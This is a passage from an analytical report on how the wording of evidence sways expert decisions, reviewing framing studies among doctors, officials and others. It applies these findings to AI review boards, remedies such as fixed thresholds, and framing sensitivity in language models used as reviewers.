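Asking "should we withhold?" instead of "should we deploy?" is therefore unlikely to change many decisions by itself, as long as the same rule settles the unclear cases. The best evidence that wording has some effect comes from the 1970s surveys, in which about twice as many Americans would "not allow" a Communist to speak as would "forbid" it. If reviewers are similarly reluctant to endorse harsh verbs, asking them whether to "block" a system would lead to a few more deployments than asking whether to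 "approve" it. But the survey respondents were answering an interviewer's question about politics and, unlike reviewers, had no file of evidence to consult.

The question matters much more when it changes the decision rule without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital's review group has nine members and needs six votes to pass a motion. Five members want to deploy a triage tool and four want to withhold it, however the question is worded. If the chair asks "should we deploy?", the motion gets five votes and fails, so the hospital withholds the tool. If the chair asks "should we withhold?", the motion gets four votes and fails, so the hospital deploys it.

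## Whether experts resist framing

Since 1982, researchers have tested whether framing affects the judgements of doctors, health officials, aid staff, politicians, intelligence agents, philosophers and economists. Most of these groups responded to wording about as much as other people did. An organisation may therefore be wrong to expect experienced reviewers to give the same answer whether a system is described as "95% accurate" or "wrong in 5% of cases". The evidence is indirect, because these experts were judging treatments, budgets and policies rather than AI systems, and some of the tasks were much more like an AI review than others.

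### Surgery or radiation

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic illnesses to imagine they had lung cancer. They chose between surgery, which kills some patients straight away, and radiation therapy, which is safer at first but leaves fewer people alive after five years.

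One version of the problem gave the results as survival, and the other gave the same results as deaths. In the survival version, of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation therapy the figures are 100, 77 and 22. All three groups found surgery more attractive when they read the survival version. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that, across the whole experiment, 75% chose surgery after the survival wording and 58% after the mortality wording. The figures usually quoted for the doctors are 84% and 50%, as in *Puzzle*, a teaching exercise from Statistics.com.

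Surgery is the riskier choice, so positive wording made people more willing to take a risk, the opposite of its effect in the disease problem. McNeil and colleagues thought the difference between no deaths and 10 deaths during treatment felt larger than the difference between 100 survivors and 90.

Macchi and Zulato suspected that many people had misread the original problem's death figures. They gave the problem to 150 students in Milan, a third of whom studied medicine and a third statistics. The students chose surgery 81% of the time after the survival wording and 20% of the time after the mortality wording. The correlation between wording and choice was 0.52 among the medical students, 0.74 among the statistics students and 0.60 among the rest, though groups of 50 are too small to rank reliably.

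Several students complained that the numbers in the mortality version didn't add up. In that version, 10 of 100 patients die during surgery, 32 have died by one year and 66 by five years. Each figure includes the one before, but some students added them together and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, which makes radiation look safer, although more patients have died by five years with radiation (78) than with surgery (66). In further experiments with 180 and 430 participants, the framing effect disappeared when Macchi and Zulato listed only the new deaths in each period (10, then 22, then 34), which readers could add correctly.

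Nobody knows how many of the doctors in 1982 made this mistake, but reviewers of an AI system could easily make it. If a report gives running totals of 5 serious errors by March, 12 by June and 20 by September, a hurried reader may add them up and count 37 errors instead of 20.

Doctors' responses to framing also depend on the case. Christensen and colleagues (1995), in *Pervasiveness of Framing Effects Among Physicians and Medical Students*, tested a range of clinical scenarios and found an effect in only a few. *Human decision-making in medicine*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, reports a typical framing effect when physicians chose a treatment for patients with haemophilia, but none when the patients injected drugs. The lung-cancer result is therefore a poor guide to how often wording changes medical decisions.

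### Doctors and health officials reading trial results

A reviewer's job is more like reading a clinical trial than imagining an illness. In *Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias*, Perneger and Agoritsas (2011) surveyed doctors and recently hospitalised patients in Geneva by post about an invented trial, in which a new drug saved more lives than an old one but had more side effects. Each person read one of four descriptions of the trial and was asked whether the new drug was more effective. Replies came from 1,431 doctors and 1,121 patients.

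| Description of the results | Doctors who rated the new drug more effective | Patients who did |
|---|---|---|
| 96% survived with the new drug, 94% with the old | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| 4% died with the new drug, 6% with the old | 68.3% | 66.8% |
| The new drug reduced deaths by a third | 93.8% | 89.3% |
| All three | 69.8% | 71.2% |

None of the differences between doctors and patients was statistically significant. The first two rows are a clean test of equivalence framing, because "96% survived" and "4% died" give the same information. For doctors, the two rows differ by 16.5 percentage points, or about 0.38 standard deviations.

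Negative wording helped the new drug. A fall in deaths from 6% to 4% removes a third of them, while a rise in survival from 94% to 96% adds only about 2% to the survivors, so the improvement looks bigger when described in terms of deaths. An AI system that is slightly more accurate than an organisation's staff could benefit in the same way. If radiologists are right in 94% of cases and a screening system in 96%, reviewers may be more impressed by error rates of 6% and 4%. A vendor who describes only its own system would probably still do better with the accuracy figure.

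The Geneva doctors' odds of preferring the new drug were half as high after the survival wording as after the mortality wording. Hunsicker and colleagues' results for AI systems are inconsistent with an effect that strong. However, the doctors only had to say which drug worked better, while participants in the AI study had to weigh accuracy against transparency and make a choice.

The third description in the table isn't equivalent to the others. Deaths would also fall by a third if they went from 6 in 100,000 to 4 in 100,000, and a doctor who reads only "a third" cannot tell which is true. If p₀ is the risk without a treatment and p₁ the risk with it, the usual measures are:

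relative risk reduction = (p₀ − p₁) / p₀

absolute risk reduction = p₀ − p₁

number needed to treat = 1 / (p₀ − p₁)

If a drug lowers the risk of death from 2% to 1%, the relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is one percentage point. The number needed to treat is 100, meaning that 100 people must take the drug to prevent one death. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk* reports how general practitioners responded to almost exactly this example. They imagined being a 55-year-old woman offered a drug for ten years. When told the drug would cut the risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, 68% of 132 doctors would take it. When told it would raise the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, only 18% of 136 would. In a second example, with a high-risk patient and a 33% reduction, the figures were 86% and 16%.

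Doctors who saw only the relative figure had to guess the starting risk, and some may have guessed that it was high. Their answers are therefore easier to understand than a different response to two equivalent wordings, but the effect on their decisions was also far larger.

Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995), in *Evidence based purchasing*, tested people who made decisions for an organisation. They sent a questionnaire to all 182 members of 13 health authorities and similar bodies in the Anglia and Oxford region of England, which decided what care the health service would buy locally. The members rated how willing they would be to fund programmes for breast screening and for cardiac rehabilitation. Each set of four programmes was really one set of trial results in four formats:

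| Format | Cardiac rehabilitation | Breast screening |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | Deaths fall by 20% | Deaths fall by 34% |
| Absolute risk reduction | Deaths fall by 3 percentage points | Deaths fall by 0.06 percentage points |
| Patients who survive | A rise from 84% to 87% | A rise from 99.82% to 99.88% |
| Number needed to treat | 31 people | 1,592 people |

Fahey and colleagues found that members scored both programmes significantly higher when the results were given as a relative risk reduction than when they were given in the other formats. The gap was wider for breast screening, because when few people die of a disease, a large relative reduction can amount to a tiny absolute one. Only three of the 140 members who replied noticed that the four programmes had the same results, and none of the three claimed any training in epidemiology.

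An AI screening system raises the same problem, since most people who attend screening do not have cancer. If the system cuts missed cancers from 3 to 2 per 1,000 scans, its sponsor can truthfully promise "a third fewer missed cancers", and a sceptic can truthfully write that the hospital would have to use it on 1,000 scans to find one more cancer.

*Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl and colleagues, 2011) supports these findings. It reviewed 35 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Relative risk reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones by 0.66 standard deviations, although people understood the two about equally well. Overall, health professionals and members of the public did not differ. The studies show that formats change opinions and intentions, but none measured what people went on to do, so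 they can't show how often formats change care.

### Aid staff, politicians and public managers

Studies of policy officials have mostly used versions of the disease problem. In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) surveyed staff at the World Bank and at Britain's Department for International Development, which then ran the country's overseas aid. In the survey, which coincided with the 2014 Ebola epidemic, staff read about a disease that would infect 12,000 people and chose which treatment the health authorities should use. One treatment would save 4,000 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone.

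Of the staff who read about lives saved, 22% chose the gamble, compared with 65% of those who read about deaths. The gap barely changed when Banuri and colleagues adjusted for age, grade, location, degree subject and whether the person worked on health. This adjustment doesn't show whether the framing affected health specialists less than their colleagues, and the researchers did not report testing that. The lives-saved version also left out the fact that the other 8,000 people would die, so some staff may have assumed those people would recover.

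In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested national politicians in Canada and Israel and members of Belgium's parliaments, along with citizens of each country. The paper's supporting materials give the results for 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens. The table compares these results with those for the aid staff and for the students in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment.

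| Group | Chose the gamble when outcomes were lives saved | Chose it when they were deaths | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 1981 | 28% | 78% | 50 |
| World Bank and UK aid staff | 22% | 65% | 43 |
| Politicians | 41% | 80% | 39 |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% | 35 |

The politicians took more risks than the citizens under both wordings, but the gap between the wordings was about the same for both groups (39 points against 35), and the small difference could easily be due to chance. Sheffer and colleagues write that politicians are "as or more subject" to common anomalies than other people. Their framing data suggest that politicians are about as susceptible as citizens, and the "more" comes from other tasks, such as one in which 84% of politicians and 71% of citizens voted to put more public money into a loan programme that had fallen short.

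Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that wording also changed the stated risk preferences of 440 local politicians in the United States. Bellé, Belardinelli and Cantarelli (2018), in *Prospect Theory Goes Public*, found that the framing of outcomes influenced public managers' and employees' decisions in all five experiments that tested it, across several areas of policy and management. In a separate study, Belardinelli found that asking Italian local managers to justify their choices did not protect them from framing effects when they evaluated services.

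Most organisations never have to choose between a certain number of deaths and a gamble, and framing has smaller effects on more ordinary problems. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, gave students and professionals the disease problem and three scenarios about European economic policy with the same structure. The disease problem produced the usual result, with a majority choosing the certain option when the text described gains and the gamble when it described losses. In the economic scenarios, a majority also chose the certain option when the text described gains. When it described losses, participants had no clear preference in two scenarios and leaned slightly towards the gamble in the third. Framing had no significant effect on a separate question about trading unemployment against inflation.

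Kuehnhanss and colleagues also looked at the qualifications and experience that governments use to recruit officials. People with more of these were about as susceptible to framing as people with less, and only the wording consistently predicted the choice.

### Why experience might make the effect larger

In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* (2014), Reyna, Chick and colleagues gave 30 problems about risky choices to American intelligence agents, college students and other adults. The agents, whose work involves such choices, showed larger framing effects than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The other adults fell between the two groups.

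The researchers had predicted this from fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna (2012) sets out in *A new intuitionism*. According to the theory, people store information in two forms at once: the exact words and numbers, and the gist, or basic meaning. As people gain experience, they rely more on the gist.

In the disease problem, the gist of the positive version is a choice between saving some people and taking a chance that saves either some people or nobody. Saving some is better than saving nobody, so the certain option looks better. The gist of the negative version is a choice between some people dying and a chance that either some die or nobody does. Nobody dying is better, so the gamble looks better. A person who works through the numbers instead will find that both options save 200 people on average, and has less reason to choose differently in the two versions. Reyna describes a surprising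 finding that fits the theory, which is that framing effects grow when researchers remove the numbers from the problem. If the effect came from the way people process the numbers, removing them should weaken it.

Intelligence agents can rarely rely on exact figures, so it is useful for them to look for the gist. Experienced AI reviewers may have the same habit, having learned to skim a long file and ask whether the system is basically safe. They might then read "wrong in 5% of cases" as "it makes mistakes" and "95% accurate" as "it works".

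Only a few dozen agents took part, and they may have differed from the students in ways other than experience. The students looked as biased as the agents after a change to the experiment meant to make them rely more on gist, which supports the theory. But the politicians and aid staff had also spent years making consequential decisions, and they showed no more bias than the public or the original students.

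### Philosophers and economists

Training in careful reasoning may not protect people from framing either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers a version of the disease problem and a set of moral dilemmas. The philosophers showed substantial framing effects, no smaller than those of academics in other fields. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they already knew about loss-aversion framing, had held a stable opinion on the issue or were experts on it. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other descriptions of the case did not reduce the effects.

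Gächter and colleagues (2009) found a more encouraging result in *Are Experimental Economists Prone to Framing Effects?*, which studied economists registering for a conference on their own subject. The economists did not know they were being studied. Everyone would pay less by registering early, but some were told of a discount for registering early and others of a penalty for registering late. Among PhD students, 93% registered early when the message mentioned a penalty and 67% when it mentioned a discount. The wording had no detectable effect on more senior economists.

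The senior economists may have recognised the framing, since some of them studied its effects. Or they may have cared less about the fee, had an employer who paid it, or had a fixed routine for booking conferences. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it shows that trained people can respond to framing when their own money or their department's is at stake.

### The average effect

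Kühberger (1998) combined 136 papers on risky choices, with nearly 30,000 participants, and found an average framing effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Kuehnhanss and colleagues infer from this meta-analysis that experts are susceptible to framing, though perhaps less than students.

Later work suggests that the effect is real and not a product of selective publication. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalysed the same papers using p-curve, which estimates the true effect from the pattern of statistically significant results. They estimated an effect of 0.52, and 0.56 for experiments published in 2016. P-curve tends to overestimate the average when effects vary a lot from task to task, as they do here, but their analysis showed no sign that researchers had produced the effect by selecting results.

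Piñon and Gambara (2005) estimated an average effect of about 0.44 for risky-choice framing but only 0.26 for attribute framing, which includes accuracy and error rates. The risky-choice average is therefore a poor guide to how people respond to an accuracy rate. An experiment would need about 230 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.26 reliably. Few studies of professionals have been that large, so a null result from a small sample of experts is weak evidence that they resist framing.

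The size of the framing effect often depends more on the task than on who is doing it. On the same scale, the effect was about 1.0 for the aid staff in the disease problem and about 0.38 for the Geneva doctors responding to survival and mortality rates. When experts and others face the same task, the differences between them are mostly too small to detect. The intelligence agents are an exception because they were more susceptible to framing than others, and the senior economists may have been less susceptible.

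### Subject knowledge and statistical skill

Subject knowledge and skill with numbers are different abilities and may protect against different errors. Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, asked people to rate students from exam results worded as, for example, 74% correct or 26% incorrect. People who were less comfortable with numbers responded more strongly to the wording, presumably because those who were more comfortable could easily convert one figure into the other.

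This skill helps most when a problem involves a calculation. A health-authority member who knows the formulas can see that a 20% fall in deaths and a rise in survival from 84% to 87% could describe the same programme. In the disease problem, the calculation shows only that the two options save the same number of people on average, so wording can still influence whether someone chooses to gamble. Statistical skill also didn't help the Milan statistics students, who had to interpret an ambiguous sentence before they could do the arithmetic.

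Subject knowledge can bring strong opinions. Banuri and colleagues tested this with a table of results adapted from an experiment by Kahan and colleagues. In Kahan's table, 223 people who used a skin cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users got better and 21 got worse. The table favours not using the cream, because 75% of users improved compared with 84% of non-users, but the cream seems to work if one looks only at the 223 users who got better.

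When the table was labelled as being about skin cream, 65% of the aid staff drew the right conclusion. When it was about whether raising the minimum wage helped the poor, only 45% did, which is worse than guessing. Staff were more likely to misread the table when the right answer conflicted with their views on inequality. Economics graduates did better on both versions, but their accuracy fell about as much as everyone else's when the topic was the minimum wage. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, rather than a framing effect in the strict sense. It could also affect an AI review if a member who strongly favours or dislikes AI has to interpret a table of trial results.

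### Hypothetical and real decisions

Nearly all of these experiments used invented cases. A doctor who imagines having cancer has less reason to check the figures than one who has it, so the experiments could overstate framing effects. But people often make real decisions when they are tired or short of time, which could make the effects larger.

The evidence from real decisions is thin but suggests that framing still has an effect. Besides the conference fees, Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite Bütler and Maréchal's (2007) study of a Swiss referendum, in which citizens voted on the same day on two nearly identical proposals to lower the retirement age. The parties made similar recommendations on both, but the approval rates differed by almost seven percentage points, largely because of the titles. Kuehnhanss and colleagues count this as equivalence framing, but the titles stressed different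 things, so it is better evidence for emphasis framing. The voters were also ordinary citizens rather than experts.

Researchers have mostly studied framing in clinical work through interviews and observation. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care*, a review of research on emergency clinicians, found three studies that reported framing effects. In one, Marsden and colleagues saw signs of framing in 5 of 10 interviews. An interview can show that a colleague's description of a patient influenced a clinician's account, but not what the clinician would have done after a different description.

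### Seeing one description or several

In most of these experiments, each person saw only one version of the problem, but seeing more than one doesn't reliably make people consistent. The health-authority members had all four formats in front of them, and nearly all still rated the programmes differently. Frisch (1993), whom Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite, found framing effects even among people who agreed, when they thought about it, that the two versions should be treated alike.

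When people see several descriptions of the same choice, one seems to dominate, and which one depends on the problem. In Geneva, doctors who read all three descriptions answered much like those who read only the death rates. But *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* reports that people playing doctors or patients in the surgery problem chose surgery more often when they saw survival rates, alone or with mortality rates, than when they saw only mortality rates.

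### Cadets and advice from an AI

The most direct recent evidence on professional training and AI concerns how people respond to advice, rather than whether experts resist framing. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

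In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for the public. They rejected correct recommendations about as often as the public did (44.4% against 45.1%). The cadets' training may explain their resistance to bad advice, but the groups differed in other ways. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar, and the cadets had done much better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%). The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, knowledge of AI, age and sex.

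Some participants read that their adviser, human or AI, had completed extensive testing and training, and others that testing was still under way, though the experiment didn't test framing. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for the well-tested adviser (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made hardly any difference to the public (11.7% against 11.4%).

The better-trained group therefore paid more attention to testing, which is a real difference between advisers. A reviewer needs to notice such differences and ignore changes in wording that carry no information. The West Point results give no reason to assume that someone who is good at noticing real differences will also be good at ignoring wording.

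### What this implies for AI review boards

The closest parallels to an AI review board are the Geneva doctors, who compared a new product with an old one, and the English health-authority members, who decided what to fund. Both groups had relevant knowledge, and both responded to how researchers presented the results. A board that reads a one-page summary with a single headline figure is in a similar position. Its members' seniority may not protect them, especially if the figure is a relative reduction in a rare kind of error.

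The parallel is weaker for a board that has a long file, several weeks to decide and a threshold fixed in advance. If a rule sets the maximum error rate at 5%, a system with an error rate of 6% fails, even if it is described as 94% accurate. Wording can have more influence on questions the threshold doesn't settle, such as whether an improvement is worth the cost. The parallel is also weaker because the Geneva doctors were giving an opinion about which drug was more effective and did not have to decide whether to prescribe it.

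Boards also decide as groups, while most of these experts answered alone. Discussion may not be enough to remove the effect. The World Bank's *Policy professionals can't defeat their own biases* (2018) summarises a small follow-up in which British aid staff answered alone and then again after talking in pairs. Their answers to the framing problem did not really change.

A vote can magnify a shared bias. Suppose nine board members judge independently whether a new system is better than the current staff, and each responds to wording as the Geneva doctors did. With survival-style figures, each member has a 51.8% chance of saying yes, and a majority says yes about 54% of the time. With error-style figures, each member's chance is 68.3%, and a majority says yes about 88% of the time. The gap doubles from about 16 points for one member to about 33 for the board, because all the members read the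 same summary and its wording biases them in the same direction.

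## What reduces the influence of wording in a review

A hospital that wants to reduce the influence of wording on its review board could rewrite the summary that members read, change how members work or bring in different reviewers. In most tests of these remedies, students or other volunteers made hypothetical choices or chose between small sums of money. A few tests used professionals, but none took place during a real review of an AI system.

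### Both wordings on the same page

A form could require vendors to report every result as both successes and failures, such as "right on 950 of 1,000 images, wrong on 50". Readers would not have to work out the second figure, and vendors could not choose which figure to show them.

Seeing both wordings doesn't make people consistent, though. *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability* (Vieider, 2008) put two versions of a choice on one page for 166 volunteers at a Dutch university. In one version, they received €20 and could add €5 for certain or take a 25% chance of adding €20. In the other, they received €40 and could give up €15 for certain or take a 75% chance of losing €20. In both versions, the safe option leaves them with €25, and the gamble leaves them with a 25% chance of €40 and a 75% chance of €20. Of the 85 people who answered anonymously, 46 chose the safe option in one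 version and the gamble in the other.

Those people answered two questions, while a reviewer who sees both wordings answers only one. The Geneva doctors who read every description are a closer match to that reviewer, and they answered much like the doctors who read only the death rates.

The main benefit of printing both figures is equal treatment. A hospital that sees every vendor's results stated in the same two ways has no reason to approve one system and refuse another with identical results. This doesn't work if one figure is in the headline and the other is in a footnote.

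### Counts and absolute risks

Percentages also don't show how many people a result affects. Suppose a screening system finds 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy scans. If a hospital takes 10,000 scans a year and 60 show cancer, the system will find 54 cancers, miss 6 and wrongly flag 497 healthy scans. Only about one flagged scan in ten will show cancer, which few readers would guess from the percentages.

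In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 doctors problems like this one. The doctors worked out the chance of disease correctly 10% of the time when given percentages and 46% of the time when given counts. The Cochrane review of formats also found that people understood counts better. Even with counts, the doctors got more than half of the answers wrong, so the form should give readers the calculated answer.

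Counts can also influence reviewers through the choice of denominator. "Six missed cancers in 10,000 scans" sounds much safer than "6 of 60 cancers missed", although both describe the same system. A review form therefore also needs to specify the denominators, and use the same ones for the system and for the staff it would assist or replace.

### Reasons for each option

Writing down the case for each side of a choice might counter a description that draws attention to one of them. In *Framing Effect Debiasing in Medical Decision Making*, Almashat and colleagues (2008) asked some participants to list the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. The framing effect appeared among the other participants but not among those who wrote the lists.

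The timing of written reasons may matter. Milch, Weber and colleagues (2009), in *From individual preference construction to group decisions*, asked everyone to write down their reasons after choosing, and wording still affected choices in a version of the disease problem. By then people may have been defending a decision they had already made. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

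Asking for reasons can introduce a new bias, because people who must justify a choice tend to favour whichever option is easiest to defend. If reviewers expect to be blamed for the system's errors but not for the errors it would have prevented, refusal may be the easiest option to defend. The form should therefore include questions about both the harm of refusing and the harm of deploying.

### Accountability for the process

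An organisation can hold reviewers accountable for whether the system worked (outcome accountability) or for how well they weighed the evidence (process accountability). Outcome accountability creates the fear of blame that led the clinic in Lehner and Yeo's model to refuse a helpful system. Under process accountability, reviewers who followed a sound procedure are not blamed for a bad result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes experiments in which process accountability made people better at judging probabilities and less likely to keep investing in something just because they had already spent money on it.

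Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability can weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the details. It helps most when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they do not know.

Vieider's experiment tested whether people are less influenced by framing when they expect to discuss their choices. 85 participants answered anonymously, and 81 were told in advance that an experimenter would interview them about their choices. The interview group took almost seven minutes longer, and 38% of them chose inconsistently when the wording changed, compared with 54% of the anonymous group. This is a fairly small effect (a correlation of 0.16). Nearly all of the improvement was in the usual pattern, in which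 people play safe with gains and gamble with losses. The share of people who did this fell from 39% to 25%, while the share who did the opposite hardly changed. Playing for real money did not reduce inconsistency.

Later tests have given mixed results, though few of them concern wording. Vieider (2009), in *The effect of accountability on loss aversion*, reported that accountability also reduced loss aversion, and Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider (2012), in *Risk-taking for others under accountability*, found the same when people's choices affected others. But Schulz-Hardt and Rollwage (2023) found no effect of process or outcome accountability on loss aversion in two experiments. They then closely replicated the 2009 study with almost twice as many participants and again found no effect.

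Findings from professionals are more encouraging, but they concern care with evidence rather than framing. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, 85 judges and other legal professionals assessed whether a chief executive had mismanaged a bankrupt organisation. Those who expected to explain their judgement face to face remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes about it. In two earlier samples, the researchers had mentioned accountability only in the written instructions and some participants missed it, so reviewers may also miss a note at the bottom of a review form.

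Most of the research took place outside organisations. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. About three-quarters of the samples were students, and accountability consistently had larger effects on students than on professionals.

Process accountability also has drawbacks. In the ten-month forecasting tournament described in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods. Those who answered for both also did better than those who answered for their methods alone. The forecasters learned repeatedly whether they had been right, whereas a hospital reviews few systems and never sees what would have happened if it had decided otherwise. That is a reason to judge its reviewers mainly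 on process, with a check on results after each system has been in use for some time.

Patil and colleagues warn that participants in most experiments did not know what their evaluators considered a good procedure, so they had to think hard. Staff in a real organisation usually know, and may follow the accepted procedure even if it is bad. When *Do the Right Thing* simulated a meeting with advertising professionals, accountability sometimes led them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information. A reviewer who reports to the system's sponsor could easily do the same.

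Even asking for an explanation involves framing. Patil and colleagues point out that "we ask that you explain" is a polite request, while "you will be required to explain" is a demand.

### Group discussion

Discussion should help if one member can show the others that two descriptions mean the same thing. It can also strengthen an opinion that everyone already shares. In *Group diversity and decision quality*, Yaniv (2011) asked people to choose between a risky and a risk-free option, first alone and then in a group. The framing effect grew in groups whose members had all read the same wording and fell to zero in groups whose members had read different wordings.

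Other experiments have had mixed results for groups in which everyone has read the same wording. Milch and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Neale and colleagues, in which groups were less susceptible to wording than individuals, and a 1993 study by Paese and colleagues, in which groups were more susceptible, at least when the text described gains. Milch and colleagues recruited existing groups from campus organisations and work teams, and these were about as susceptible as individuals on the disease problem. Like Yaniv, Paese and colleagues found that wording had a smaller effect when people had read both versions. In their study, people read one version alone and the other in the group.

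A hospital could therefore give half of its reviewers each wording. Take the nine-member board whose members respond as the Geneva doctors did. If five members read survival-style figures and four read error-style ones, a majority favours the system about 72% of the time. If four read the first and five the second, the figure is about 76%. When all nine read the same wording, the choice of wording moved it from 54% to 88%. (These calculations assume that members vote without discussion.)

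Mixing the wordings makes the board more consistent, not necessarily more accurate. It also does nothing about a fact that both versions leave out.

### Independent assessors

An assessor with no stake in a purchase has less reason to prefer a flattering description, but may still be influenced by it. In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, students and professional regulators read nine pieces of evidence against a chief executive and nine in his favour. Those who read the incriminating evidence last judged him more harshly, and the order affected the regulators slightly more than the students.

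Almost half of the regulators, however, recalled the evidence without a single mistake, compared with 8% of the students. An assessor can use this care to calculate the results from the hospital's own records before seeing the sponsor's summary. If the assessor only comments on the summary, the board will read the sponsor's wording twice, the second time with an expert's approval. An independent assessor also helps little if they don't do the work, as with QinetiQ's advice on the Nimrod safety case.

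No experiment has measured how much an independent assessor reduces the effect of framing on a review, so the argument for using one is based on reasoning and a few well-documented failures.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

A threshold reduces the influence of wording because reviewers have to compare a number with a limit, however the summary describes that number. The managers in Domin and Klawitter's study were somewhat stricter when they saw a score and a limit than when they saw a verdict, though the score also gave them more information.

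Choosing the measure and the limit before a trial offers no protection if somebody can change them once the result is known. Suppose a hospital decides in advance to reject a triage tool if nurses miss more emergencies with it than without it. The tool fails, and its sponsor then proposes counting only the missed emergencies that caused lasting harm. The new measure may be reasonable, but the sponsor would probably not have suggested it if the tool had passed.

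Developers have revised their own thresholds. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe, along with more familiar dangers. Under the framework, OpenAI could not release a model that still rated "high" in any tracked category even with safeguards. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

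Those may be better tools against propaganda than a test before release, since the harm depends heavily on who uses a model and how. But under the revised framework, no level of persuasive skill in a model can trigger a threshold. Anthropic's 2026 decision to roll back its commitment to pause training was a bigger change of the same kind, because it altered what a company must do when it crosses a limit.

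An organisation needs a way to change a threshold it chose early if the threshold turns out to be bad. It can date each rule, publish the reasons for any change and apply the new version only to systems it has not yet tested. A sponsor could then improve the rule but couldn't use the change to rescue a particular product.

### Whether an AI model is a more neutral reviewer

In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews of new features. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex problems. According to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering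 automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

A language model's neutrality as a reviewer depends on how it responds to wording. It has no career to protect and does not get tired at the end of a long file, but it learned from text that people wrote, and in a system like Meta's it reads answers written by the team that wants to launch.

Westover (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Ethics*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 5,000 invented organisational dilemmas, such as whether to disclose a safety problem. Across 14,306 usable responses, the models endorsed the questionable action 12.0 percentage points more often when resources were scarce, and 11.3 points less often when the consequences were severe. Describing a fair procedure lowered endorsement by 10.1 points, though Westover had predicted an increase.

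The descriptions changed the facts as well as the words, so these are not framing effects in the strict sense. A company that is running out of money is in a different position from a rich one, and severe harm is a good reason to refuse. (Westover compares the results with a 22-point shift in the classic disease problem, but that shift was 50 points.) The models' justifications are more worrying, because they relied more on overall benefits when resources were scarce and more on duties when the stakes were high. A reviewer who reads only one response could mistake the reasons in it for fixed principles.

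Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested five models on choices between three options with equal expected values. In a story about a championship match, the models took the biggest gamble 86% of the time when their team was behind and 1% when the scores were level. But in a story about changing careers, they chose the safe option more often when facing a loss. Framing had little effect in a story about a business merger. When Payne removed the stories and gave two of the models only the mathematics, the pattern that prospect theory predicts disappeared.

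The frames changed the situation here too. A coach 15 points behind with two minutes left should gamble, since a safe strategy guarantees defeat. The mathematical version is more useful to a review group because it suggests that a model given only figures may be more consistent than one given a story.

The effects are still large in stricter tests. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used problems like the disease problem, with the same facts stated as gains and as losses. When the models answered directly, they chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often after the loss wording. The gap usually shrank when the models could first read cards with more details. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 62 points to 4, but for GPT-4o-mini it was 60 points without cards and 66 with four. Most of the added details counted against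 the gamble, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the models had new reasons to choose the safe option.

This study also shows why it matters who defines a measure. The researchers decided in advance that a gap of less than 10 points was acceptable. GPT-4.1 needed to read two cards to meet that standard under the measure in their original plan, and four under the one they later made their main measure, which gives every topic equal weight. They reported both results and gave a good reason for the change, but a vendor could have published only the two-card result.

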